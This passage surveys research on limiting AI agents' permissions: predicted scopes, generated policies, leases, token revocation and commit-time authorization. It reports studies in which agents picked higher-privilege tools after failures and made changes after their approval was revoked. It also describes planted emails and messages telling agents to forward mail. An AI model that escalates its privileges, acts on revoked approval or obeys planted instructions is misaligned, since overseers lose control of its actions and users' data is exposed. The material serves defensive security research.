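Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), proposed three layers that must all agree before an agent receives a permission:

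1. A role limit sets the most that any agent in a department may hold.
2. A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. Prohibition rules break up pairs that company policy does not allow together, such as reading a database and making web requests.

Noyan tested the design in September 2026 in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 synthetic task descriptions from six departments of an invented company. Each description is labeled with the minimum set of permissions the task requires, out of 15 possible permissions. For the classifier, Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100.

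To measure exposure, Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the next eight a weight of 2 and the last three a weight of 1. An agent with all 15 scores (4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31. The table shows how much of this score each arrangement removed on average.

| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
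| Role limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier produced almost all of the reduction. The role limit added only 0.2 percentage points, all from two tasks in which it removed a permission the task needed. The measure counts such mistakes as successes, and an agent with no permissions would score 100%, so the middle column is not very informative without the last column.

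Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six worked examples in its instructions. It left out a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large, but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23%. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large, the stricter of the two, for security, because an attacker can't use a permission that was never granted. But if one task in five stalls or sends the user a request, users again face the permission prompts that prediction was meant to avoid.

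Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deployment: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the permission types. No configuration met both. Using a fixed allowlist for decisions about external email raised precision to 0.94, but 18% of tasks still lacked a needed permission.

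The prohibition rules had no effect when used after the trained classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the role limits in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the pair, but were blocked because the role contained both. Checking the pair only when an agent tries to use the second permission should allow those tasks, though Noyan has not tested this.

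All 600 descriptions are of legitimate work, so the results do not cover descriptions that an attacker has poisoned. No agent carried out the tasks, so the 21% includes only needs that were evident from the description. For example, no classifier given only the sentence "Fix the failing build in A" can tell whether the fault is in A or in B.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design for coding agents that makes the same trade-off. The host program turns a prediction into a limit for the whole task before any text from the repository is available. A planted comment therefore cannot influence the limit, but the build log that points to B cannot influence it either.

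Suppose the developer begins the example session by asking the agent to summarise the issues in A, fix the build and deploy to staging. An accurate prediction of the permissions needed for that request is read A, write A and deploy. Granting all three for the hour comes to 180 permission-minutes, of which 70 are excess. The agent still lacks read B, which it needs from minute 30 to minute 45.

### Writing a policy from trusted context

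A system can use more than the request to work out permissions at the start of a task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context that the system's developer has declared trustworthy, such as file names and email addresses. It does not receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may perform it, what the arguments must look like and why. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy.

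In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids the agent from deleting anything and lets it send messages only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. These limits are much tighter than a general permission to send mail, but the subject-line rule relies on a guess that urgent emails will have "urgent" in the subject. If a colleague wrote about an emergency under the subject "Server down", the agent could not reply under the same subject.

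Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 invented tasks involving files and email, with five runs of each:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbidding only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0 |

They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had asked the agent to act on such messages. The tailored policies reduced usefulness about as much as a fixed ban on deletion did and stopped an attack that the ban did not, although one planted email is weak evidence.

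The policy depends on how well the model understands the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes another weakness: the agent doing the work reads untrusted text, even though the policy writer does not. An attacker who controls the agent could make it take a series of steps that the policy allows individually but that together cause harm.

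Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca cannot predict actions that depend on data the agent has yet to read. Their example is a request to carry out the instructions in a manager's email. The coding agent's need for B is another such case. The operator could declare A's dependency list from before the session to be trusted context. If B is the only library on it, the policy could include read B from the start. The agent would then have every permission it needs, but would hold four permissions for the full hour, or 240 permission-minutes. Each additional library on the list would add 60 permission-minutes, because the policy writer cannot determine which one is at fault.

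### Revising the policy as work proceeds

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change after the work has begun. Their system goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
2. After each call, the model decides whether the result might require a new policy. It sees the call but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot affect this decision.
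3. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions exactly, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P), meaning that the new policy permits no call that the old one refused, the change takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval.

A swap counts as widening under this test. If the model proposed replacing write access to A with read access to B, the proposal would need approval even though the number of permissions stayed the same.

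In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools, and adding them requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Obeying it would require widening the policy again, which the approver can refuse.

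Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used for SEAgent:

| Handling of updates | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Every update accepted, including widenings | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every widening | 0% |

Automatically refusing every widening brought the rate slightly below 1.0%. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which Shi and colleagues attribute to many of the benchmark's requests stating their goals clearly. The solver's check did not contribute to the 1.0% result, which was measured with every widening allowed. That result shows that the model rarely proposed a widening that an attacker could use. When the model does propose one, the solver prevents the change from taking effect unnoticed.

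*Beyond OAuth* (2026) also reports results on AgentDojo, where its system, PAuth, admitted every legitimate task and blocked every attack. PAuth authorizes only the operations and arguments that the request implies. How far such results carry over to a build repair depends on how much of the work the request implies.

Only 6% of Progent's policy updates widened the policy, so few needed approval. The figure is low partly because updates that changed nothing counted as narrowings. A general rule also let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, so they could often get new information without a wider policy. The same rule would be risky for the coding agent. If it covered the tool that reads repositories, the agent could read C from the start.

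Without such a rule, Progent's initial policy for the example session would contain read A, write A and deploy. Adding read B at minute 30 would take one approval, and at minute 45 the model could drop read B and write A without approval. The model could also narrow the policy to read A at the start, but regaining write A at minute 10 and deploy at minute 45 would take two more approvals. The table compares the possibilities, assuming correct proposals and instant approval.

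| Method | 0–10 | 10–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 | Permission-minutes | Unneeded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from the request | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 180 | 70 | 15 |
| Predict with the dependency list | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 240 | 115 | 0 |
| Revise, with one approval | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 180 | 55 | 0 |
| Revise, with three approvals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the methods reach the same total of 180, but only one of them lets the agent finish the fix.

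### Requests the policy writer is unsure about

A language model that writes policies can be wrong without giving any sign of it. Fleming and colleagues propose that the model judging a new task should also produce two numbers. The first is the task's risk, for which they suggest taking the highest risk score among the tools in the policy. The second is the model's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, which the system could estimate by asking several models and measuring how much their policies differ. The system approves the policy by itself unless

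risk > risk threshold or uncertainty > uncertainty threshold,

in which case it goes to a human security officer.

They illustrate the rule with thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. One agent's task is to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. The firewall change has a risk score of 9.5 and the model's uncertainty is 0.75, so a person has to decide. Another agent's task is to count new sales leads and post the total on Slack. With a risk score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, it gets its permissions automatically.

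Fleming and colleagues evaluate the rule only on these two scenarios, using numbers chosen to show how it works. They ran no experiment, so nobody knows how often the model's uncertainty would be high when its policy was wrong, a question they leave to future work. A model that is confident but wrong about a low-risk tool would approve its own mistaken policy. In the coding agent's session, reading B and reading C might both fall below the risk threshold, and the outcome would then depend on whether the model correctly inferred why the agent requested them.

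In *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts what a task involves, with evidence for each item, and a solver checks the result against the policy. If the solver finds no violation but the task still looks sensitive or ambiguous, FAVA blocks it instead of passing it to a person. FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases.

That figure obscures poor results on two of the four test sets, where FAVA allowed only 1 of 16 and 2 of 56 legitimate cases. FAVA scored 90.8% and 84.4% on these sets, but a system that refused everything would have scored 92.6% and 84.4%, because most of the cases were harmful. FAVA made no errors on the other two sets, which supplied more structured cases or labelled records of the agent's actions. This suggests that the difficulty lay in working out permissions from free text, not in checking them afterwards.

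### Permissions depend on the plan

All these methods ask what a task needs, as if a task had one answer. Since different plans for the same task can need different permissions, Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions the agent currently has been granted. The agent should first look for a plan

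π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

At minute 30, the coding agent has G = {read A, write A}. One plan is to read the library's source in B and adapt A to it, which requires {read A, write A, read B}, more than G allows. Another is to return A to the previous version of the library by editing its dependency list, which requires only {read A, write A} if the build server fetches libraries by itself. If the developer only needs a working build, the second plan is adequate and the agent has no reason to ask for B. If the new version contains a security fix that A must have, the second plan does not meet q and is no longer in the set.

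When no plan fits, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the goal. Finding out which plans exist may also require access, though often less than carrying them out, so they suggest authorizing limited exploration first. The coding agent, for example, could read the build log and the list of B's releases before anyone decides whether it may read B's code.

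Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, address the step after a plan exists. MiniScope selects the permissions that cover a proposed plan, using the fact that some scopes contain others. A scope for managing a mailbox, for instance, may include reading it. It makes the selection with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers. In outline:

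minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), where x(s) is 1 if scope s is chosen and 0 if not,

so that at least one chosen scope covers each call in the plan.

Even a perfect solution minimizes permissions only for the plan the agent has already chosen. If the agent has decided to read B, MiniScope can find the narrowest scope for reading B, but it does not check whether the agent could have changed a version number instead.

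*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the further difficulty that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. Suppose the coding agent could locate the fault either by reading B or by deploying a test build to staging and looking at the errors. The sets {read A, read B} and {read A, deploy} are both minimal, since removing anything from either would make the diagnosis impossible. Counting permissions gives a tie. With weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and deployment counted as a write, the first set has the lower total, but a company that treats B's code as confidential might prefer the second. Somebody has to make that choice, either openly or by setting the weights.

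### How agents choose between tools

In practice the agent usually chooses the plan, and many agents choose higher privileges than they need. The figure of 6 agents in 11 that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* by Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), who wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including coding, databases and healthcare. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any one of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human experts then removed the doubtful cases.

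The agent has up to five turns. The lower-privilege tools return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Faults made a large difference even for models with low rates. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged runs, 48 followed a failure. It started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

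Yang and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately, so the rates do not show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. But they are a reason to be suspicious when an agent requests more authority just after a tool fails. If the coding agent asks for write access to B after a connection error, the error is no evidence that the task has changed, and retrying the read may be enough. Once tools began to fail, instructing agents to prefer lower privileges helped only a little, but additional training that rewarded using the least powerful tool sufficient for the task reduced the problem substantially.

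Elastic least privilege relies on agents changing their choices when they can see the cost of authority. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, running all 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model with the largest drop. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the content.

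For most models, however, the information alone mainly delayed the switch to higher-privilege tools until the agent had tried all the lower-privilege ones. Combining it with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any higher-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In almost half of the scenarios, that model still either failed to finish or used a higher-privilege tool the task did not require. None of the five conditions enforced a budget, so it is unclear how much a hard limit would add.

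## Expiry, revocation and checks at the moment of action

An agent may keep permissions longer than its task needs them, even when those needs are known. In the example session, the agent stops needing write A and read B at minute 45, and every other permission at minute 60. A permission can end when its time limit runs out (expiry) or when somebody withdraws it early (revocation). In both cases, the agent may still hold a working token or have a request under way, so it can keep some authority after the records show that the permission has ended.

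### How each model limits time

Basic RBAC has no clock. Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari (2001), in *TRBAC*, added one by letting administrators control when each role is available. Users can activate a role only if they hold it and it is available at that moment. Administrators can change a role's availability in three ways:

- A schedule can make the role of night-duty doctor available every night.
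- A trigger can link roles, so that the night nurse's role becomes available whenever the night doctor's does. Triggers can include a delay. For example, the trainee nurse's role becomes available two hours after the day nurse's.
- A direct order takes effect at once or after a set delay and by default overrides schedules and triggers. It can apply to one person, such as a trainee who has done something dangerous, while the other trainees keep the role.

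If two instructions of equal priority conflict, the one that disables the role wins.

Schedules suit work shifts better than tasks. If the Developer role is available from 9:00 to 17:00 and the coding agent's session begins at 16:30, the role becomes unavailable 30 minutes later, in the middle of the fix. The model checks availability when a user activates a role, and does not clearly distinguish an available role from an active one. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) makes that distinction, so disabling a role also ends its use in open sessions. Its model also lets administrators limit how long each activation lasts, so an activation works much like a lease.

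In the other models, an attribute rule can check the time or the task's stage, a relationship can carry an expiry condition, and a lease ends unless the agent renews it. The table compares what happens at minute 45 if the fix runs five minutes over, and if it finishes on time but the operator's software fails to record that it has finished.

| Time limit | Fix continues until minute 50 | Software misses the end of the fix |
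|---|---|---|
| Developer role, 35 minutes per activation | Agent loses the role at minute 45 and has to activate it again | Role ends at minute 45 |
| Attribute rule that tests the task's stage | Agent keeps its access | Access continues until somebody corrects the stage |
| Relationship to B lasting 15 minutes | Agent loses read B until the software adds a new relationship | Relationship ends at minute 45 |
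| 15-minute leases | Agent renews read B at minute 45 | Read B ends at minute 45, write A at minute 55 |

A time limit may interrupt legitimate work, but it takes effect even if everyone forgets about it. A limit based on the task's stage follows the work more closely but needs a fallback, such as an end time in task 417's rules.

The system also needs a safe response when it cannot apply a limit. Tallam reports a case from a commercial AI platform in which the software sometimes failed to tie a user's session to one workspace. It then silently fell back to a session that covered the whole platform, so users could reach resources outside their workspace. No attacker was involved. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail whenever the software could not limit the session to one workspace.

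### How long a lease should last

Suppose the coding agent has baseline permission to read A for the whole hour. It requests each further permission when its work requires it, renews it for as long as necessary and never gives it up before it expires. The issuer ends all the agent's permissions at minute 60.

| Lease length | Write A | Read B | Deploy | Renewals | Permission-minutes | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
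| 5 minutes | 10–45 | 30–45 | 45–60 | 10 | 125 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 10–50 | 30–50 | 45–60 | 5 | 135 | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 10–55 | 30–45 | 45–60 | 2 | 135 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 10–60 | 30–60 | 45–60 | 0 | 155 | 30 |

If an agent needs a permission for m minutes and each lease lasts L minutes, it needs ⌈m/L⌉ leases (m/L rounded up to a whole number). The permission then lasts L × ⌈m/L⌉ − m minutes longer than needed, unless the session ends first. For example, the agent needs Write A for 35 minutes, so it needs three 15-minute leases and holds the permission for 45 − 35 = 10 extra minutes.

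Shorter leases do not always reduce the total. Ten-minute leases leave the same excess as 15-minute leases because the agent happens to need B for 15 minutes, and they require three more renewals. Five-minute leases leave no excess only because every stage in the example lasts a multiple of five minutes.

The cut-off at minute 60 matters much more for long leases than for short ones. Without it, the 60-minute leases would run until minutes 70, 90 and 105, adding 85 permission-minutes after the developer's session ended, while the 15-minute leases would add none.

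Parkinson and colleagues set a permission's maximum lease by dividing 60 minutes by a weight that reflects the permission's power. This gives 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and about 7 for administering. If deployment counts as writing, the example session comes to 145 permission-minutes with one renewal. The weights ignore confidentiality, so permission to read B would last twice as long as necessary even if B were private. Parkinson and colleagues also require a new credential to expire no later than its lease, so GitHub's one-hour tokens would be unsuitable for a 15-minute lease.

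Frequent renewals can interrupt an agent's access. If the developer took two minutes to approve each renewal, an agent that used 15-minute leases and asked only at expiry would lose write access twice, for four minutes in total. Requesting renewal early avoids this. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for connecting agents to services on different devices, tested early renewal on network routes rather than permissions. Routes with five-second leases were available in all 240 checks when the system renewed them every two seconds, but disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration when it did not renew them. With a two-second interval, one renewal can fail without the lease lapsing.

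But if the host program renews every lease automatically, the agent never loses a permission, so the decision point has to apply its rules again at each renewal. At minute 40 the task is still in the stage "fix-library", so the agent may keep write A. At minute 55 the stage is "release", and the decision point should refuse to renew it.

A lease can also run out during an operation. Suppose the agent begins updating twelve files in A at minute 24 and its lease ends at minute 25. If the enforcement point checks each file separately, the agent may change only half of them and leave A broken. The host program could renew the lease before starting, or the agent could prepare all twelve changes and submit them as one commit (a recorded set of changes), which the repository accepts or refuses as a whole. The enforcement point could also let operations finish once they have begun, but then the lease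 would no longer be a firm limit.

### Why a revoked token can still work

Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning they list their own permissions and expiry time and carry the issuer's digital signature. A tool can verify such a token without contacting the issuer, which saves time and keeps the tool working when the issuer is down. But this check doesn't detect revocation. If the developer withdraws read B at minute 35, a self-contained token that expires at minute 45 will keep working for another ten minutes.

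Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, describes every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created it. The problem resembles the stale copies of a relationship graph, except that the agent carries the copy. Parakhin compares four ways of limiting the damage and simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per time step:

| Method | Limit on unauthorized operations | Result in the simulation |
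|---|---|---|
| Wait for the token to expire | speed × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | speed × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Push the revocation to every holder | speed × message delay | 500 |
| Allow only n uses per token | n | 50 |

Tokens lasted 60 time steps or 50 uses, checks took place every 23 steps, and pushed messages took five steps to arrive. The figure for checks assumes a one-step delay. With the five-step delay used for pushed messages, the formula would give 2,800. Since the simulated agent worked at a constant speed, the results mostly confirm the formulas.

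The ranking changed in two other scenarios. With slower agents in a chain of delegations, each of the four methods allowed between 15 and 35 unauthorized operations on average. When suspicious behaviour triggered the revocation, frequent checks allowed about 11, while pushed revocation allowed 108.

A limit on uses is attractive because it applies however fast the agent works. If the coding agent read one file per second from B, it could read 600 files in the ten minutes after revocation, but a 50-use token would allow at most 50. However, Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging operations. Someone other than the agent also has to count the uses, and servers that accept the same token would have to share that count. A 50-use token requires contact with the issuer for about 2% of operations, compared with 10% for a 10-use token.

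Revocation also depends on someone noticing that it is needed. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger it, including the end or cancellation of the task, a leaked credential, a detected injection, unusual patterns of calls, and a change to the agent's model or instructions. They recommend pairing a lasting record of the agent's identity with short-lived, narrow authority. An operator can then suspend or retire an agent without deleting the record that investigators need to trace its actions.

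### Work that continues after the agent stops

Revoking a token does not stop requests that a service has already accepted. Suppose that at minute 58 the coding agent queues a deployment to run at minute 65. At minute 60 the operator's software cancels the task, revokes the token and ends the agent's process. The deployment still runs if the queue does not check the agent's authority again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for establishing that no such work remains. Applied to the coding agent, it would go roughly as follows:

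1. The issuer retires the current version of task 417's authority, so nobody can obtain new credentials under it.
2. Every service that could carry out the agent's work begins refusing actions that depend on the retired version. Zhu and Wang call this barrier a fence.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence took effect and what work it passed to other services.
4. A coordinator matches these reports. This step is necessary because a message can be in transit between two services while both report empty queues.

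The procedure has three possible results: the authority has ended, it has not ended, or its status is unknown. The status is unknown when a service cannot report its pending work, and the procedure does not treat a timeout as success. Work that also has independent authority from another source may continue, which is the same principle VERA applies to delegation.

Zhu and Wang tested whether an action scheduled earlier could still take effect. The action took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the authority at the issuer. Runs that also used fences blocked it, even after a restart. The tests used no outside services, so they support the procedure's logic but do not show whether commercial services would provide the reports it needs.

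### The gap between check and use

A system can check an agent's authority when a workflow starts, at each access, or before it delivers the result. Tallam explains that each has a drawback. If the developer loses access to B at minute 35, a check made only when the agent first opened B would let it continue reading. A check at each access would stop it, perhaps leaving the fix half finished. A check before delivery could keep the result from the developer, but only after the agent had done the work.

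Even a check at each access leaves a gap if the action takes effect later. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, the developer could approve a script, and someone could rewrite it before the agent runs it. The approval would still be in force and the file would have the same name, but the agent would run code the developer has never seen.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained usable after a relevant fact had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script whose contents had changed since it was approved. In the other 12, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, OpenClaw could run the approved program with different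 arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin instead of the version the user had approved.

Checking again immediately before acting would therefore solve only part of the problem. If the system records only that the user approved a certain program, a second check will accept the wrong arguments just as the first did. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that these flaws occur in real products but not how common they are.

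### Five parts of a valid justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification at the moment when an action takes lasting effect. The justification can have five parts, shown here for the coding agent's deployment:

| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A current approval covers this exact action | The developer has approved the deployment and not withdrawn the approval |
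| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Staging is still at the version the developer saw |
| Dependency | Earlier steps have finished | The project's tests have passed |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | It names the approved commit and staging |
| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled task 417 |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It can leave out the other three where they are irrelevant.

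All the required parts of an authorization have to belong to the same justification. Suppose somebody gives approval 3 for changing version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for changing that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force. A system that checks each part separately could combine the live grant from approval 3 with the current version number from approval 4 and allow the change, even though no approval for version 8 is in force.

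In logical terms, let J be a justification and p one of the required parts. The correct rule is

allowed ⟺ ∃J ∀p: p is valid in J,

which means that at least one justification is valid in every part. The faulty rule is ∀p ∃J, which accepts each part from whichever justification happens to supply it. Under the correct rule, a stale approval does no harm if another is complete. If approval 4 were still in force, the change could go ahead whatever the state of approval 3.

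Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, selects a complete justification, and the service that makes the change rechecks that justification in the same indivisible step as the change. In tests on three services, rechecking the resource before acting, but not in the same step, allowed 9 of 12 unauthorized changes. Checking the full justification in the same step blocked all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized changes.

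The single step is harder to achieve when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service then issues a short-lived reservation that can be used once, for one exact action. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. In one test, a reservation issued at time 10 was valid through time 12. Revoking the approval at time 11 did not cancel the reservation, so the agent could still act at time 12 but not at time 13. Reservations keep the delay between revocation and its effect short and predictable, but do not eliminate it.

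### How agents respond when an approval changes

Agents might avoid some of these problems by stopping when they learn that an approval has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to local services. Each agent was instructed to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparatory step or write, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool to check the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when the service did not enforce the rule.

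| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests. Agents had no way to detect 22 of the 36 changes without a signal, so the no-signal figures do not measure disobedience. They could have discovered the other 14 with their ordinary reading tools, but often didn't look. GPT, for example, went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases.

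The notices worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen made 12 of its 15 unauthorized changes because it sent the preparatory step and the change together, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and no other model did so in more than half of its runs. Even an agent that always obeys notices can act on an approval revoked just after its last check, so the service still has to enforce the rule.

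Task-success scores can miss actions taken after approval is revoked. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it immediately before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet all made the changes anyway, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

A test on the coding platform OpenHands is closer to the coding agent's work. Agents had to fix two old bugs in a software library and publish the result. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the live version, the test revoked that approval without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs with the approval check and four without it. They published to production in all 12 runs without the check and in none of the 12 with it. In 11 of the runs with the check, they published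 to staging instead, for which they had a separate approval. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the test does not show whether agents would have found it on their own. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step.

In LangChain, a framework for building agents, a person can approve a tool call that the program then executes without giving the model another turn. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the ticket behind it before execution. In the 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. In matching runs with CommitGate added, the system refused all 28. Notifying the model could not have helped, because it had no chance to respond.

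A related failure occurred without any outside change. All five models grouped two writes to the same ticket, both approved at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which made the second approval stale. LangChain executed both writes, while CommitGate refused the second. Whether that refusal is useful depends on the policy. This policy tied approval to the whole ticket, so changes to fields the agent had not read also led to refusals. Tying approval to fewer fields would avoid some of these refusals, but somebody would have to decide which fields matter.

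### Costs and assumptions

CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler authorizer that used the same evidence and the same indivisible check. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Since both authorizers ran the check, the difference measures the time added by CommitGate's way of selecting justifications, not the time it would take to add an approval check where there was none.

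Very short reservations can prevent legitimate work. When 16 workers shared one client program, the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, and almost all 100-millisecond reservations expired before they could be used. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of requests succeeded with the same 100-millisecond limit. An operator needs to measure real delays before choosing a reservation's length.

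Santos-Grueiro proved with the proof checker Lean that a service following the model makes no protected change without a complete justification. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The policy names every fact that matters.
- Every protected change passes through the service that checks it.
- The check and the change form one indivisible step.
- The systems that supply the facts are honest and do not reuse identifiers.

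The proof covers the model but not the Python programs that implement it. In the experiments, the enforcing service and the scorer applied the same rule, so the absence of unauthorized changes shows only that the software followed its policy, and the policy itself could still be wrong. For example, CommitGate would allow an untested deployment if the coding agent's policy did not require the tests to pass.

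### Limits shared by several agents

A complete justification for one action may not be enough if several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the task to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two items.

The system needs a shared record of what remains:

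remaining = limit − used − reserved

Before purchasing agent 1 places its order, the system checks that one item remains and reserves it. It has to do both in one indivisible step, for the same reason that usage control has to lock its counts. Afterwards, the remaining quantity is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the system refuses agent 2.

Agents should reserve a resource before doing the rest of their work. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 workers tried to change the same resource at once, each with a reservation tied to the resource's current version. The first change made that version obsolete, so only one request in 16 succeeded. Longer reservations did not help. No unauthorized change took place, but the other 15 workers wasted the work of preparing their requests.

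Retries can also exceed a limit. If agent 1's order times out, the shop may have completed the purchase without the confirmation getting through. If every attempt carries the same identifier, a shop that supports this can recognise the repeat and avoid a second sale. This works less reliably with AI agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If it splits the order or switches to another shop, the new request no longer matches the old one. Software outside the model therefore has to link the new attempt to the original purchase.

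Suppose the user revokes the grant after the timeout. The system can block another attempt, but whether the first one succeeded is unknown. If the system releases the reservation and the user later authorizes the purchase again, an agent may buy a second item. Keeping the reservation indefinitely could block a purchase the user still wants. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request and the grant that authorized it, and marking the outcome as unknown until the shop reports what happened.

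How quickly the system can resolve this depends on whether the service can cancel a pending request, detect duplicates or report whether a request succeeded. Detecting duplicates makes an authorized retry safe, but does not necessarily show whether the original order went through. The same applies if the coding agent may deploy only once and its connection fails at minute 59. The operator's software should check which version is running on staging before any retry.

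### What revocation cannot undo

The effect of revocation depends on how far an action has progressed. Revocation can prevent a request that the agent has not yet sent. Once a service has accepted the request, stopping it requires that service's cooperation. After the action has taken effect, someone has to repair the result, such as by refunding a purchase or restoring the staging environment to its previous version.

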